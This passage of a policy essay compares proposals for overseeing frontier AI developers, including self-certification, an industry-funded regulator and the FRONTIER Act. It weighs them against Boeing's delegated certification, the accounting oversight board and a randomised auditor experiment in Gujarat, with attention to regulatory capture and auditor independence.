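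Google's self-certification most resembles Boeing's delegated certification. In both, the company that wants to sell the product vouches for its safety, using evidence it controls. Google's version is weaker in some respects. Boeing's employees had a legal duty to the FAA when they acted for it, and the aircraft still needed the FAA's certificate before it could carry passengers. Under Google's plan, the developer's staff would answer only to the developer, and the FARO would not have to approve the release. Hassabis's plan would avoid much of this problem if the tests became compulsory and the body wrote them itself.

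### Capture and barriers to entry

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them, above all from new competitors. An industry-funded body with company representatives on its board raises that concern. The companies would help decide which models count as frontier, what tests those models must pass and how hard the tests should be. Members might agree on a lenient standard that suits them all, or on a costly one that they already meet but a newcomer could not.

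Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has criticised its larger competitors' calls for regulation in a post called "Who gets to define the rules for AI?", which Pielemeier and colleagues cite as an example of the pushback. The question is fair, because Cohere might one day have to submit an unreleased model to a body whose directors include executives from Google and OpenAI. Even if those executives acted honestly, they could learn when a competitor planned to release a model and what the model could do. Cohere also has an interest in lighter rules, because its own safety framework is thin.

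Compliance costs are probably the smaller part of the problem, at least under the FRONTIER Act. Suppose its audits and reports cost a company $10 million a year. The smallest company in the "large" tier must have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year:

$10 million ÷ $333 million = about 3 percent

That is a real cost, but it is unlikely to stop a company that can already afford to train a frontier model, and a start-up below the thresholds would avoid it. However, the bill lets the government raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training became much cheaper, a company could build an equally dangerous model and stay outside the higher tiers until Congress changed the law.

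An industry can capture its oversight body through the body's staff as well as its rules. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Google cites as one of its models, to inspect auditors. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, partly from board employees who had moved to KPMG or hoped to. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Hassabis's secret tests could leak in the same way, particularly because specialists often move between AI developers and the organisations that assess them.

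### Safeguards for auditors and the regulator

The FRONTIER Act forbids a company and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. Neither rule stops a company from replacing a strict auditor the following year. Anthropic's proposal goes further and, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, includes assigning assessors at random.

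Good experimental evidence supports this idea. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this system for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and technicians repeated some of the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. The changes made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

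The experiment changed several things at once, so its results cannot be attributed to random assignment alone. Repeat measurements also worked because pollution is easy to measure. An AI regulator could repeat some tests to check their results, but would find it harder to check an auditor's judgment that a company's safeguards were adequate. With only a few qualified assessors, random assignment might mean choosing between two organisations that both have long relationships with the developer.

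Public funding would remove another source of pressure. The Gujarat fund and the accounting board both suggest that the money need not come from general taxation. The accounting board collects a compulsory fee, which companies cannot withhold if they dislike an inspection. A FARO could pay its salaries the same way, provided that the government approved the budget and the members could not cut it. The government could also underfund the body, as it arguably does with CAISI.

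Giving outsiders seats could make it harder for the companies to hide a lenient bargain among themselves. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want civil society represented in the rules for AI. Hassabis would give seats to independent technical experts and advocates of open-source models, who may know more about AI but don't necessarily speak for the public. The SEC appoints all five members of the accounting board, and only two may be accountants. An equivalent rule would keep people from the AI industry in the minority. Directors from outside the industry would still need their own staff and access to the full audit reports. Otherwise, they would depend on the companies to explain what they were voting on.

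The 737 MAX case suggests that none of this is enough without a regulator that can examine the product. An AI regulator would need access to models before release, including versions without safeguards, and enough computing power and expertise to run tests that the developer did not choose. The FRONTIER Act gives most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions section establishes the post. That official would have six months to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and decide what qualifies a verifier for a license.
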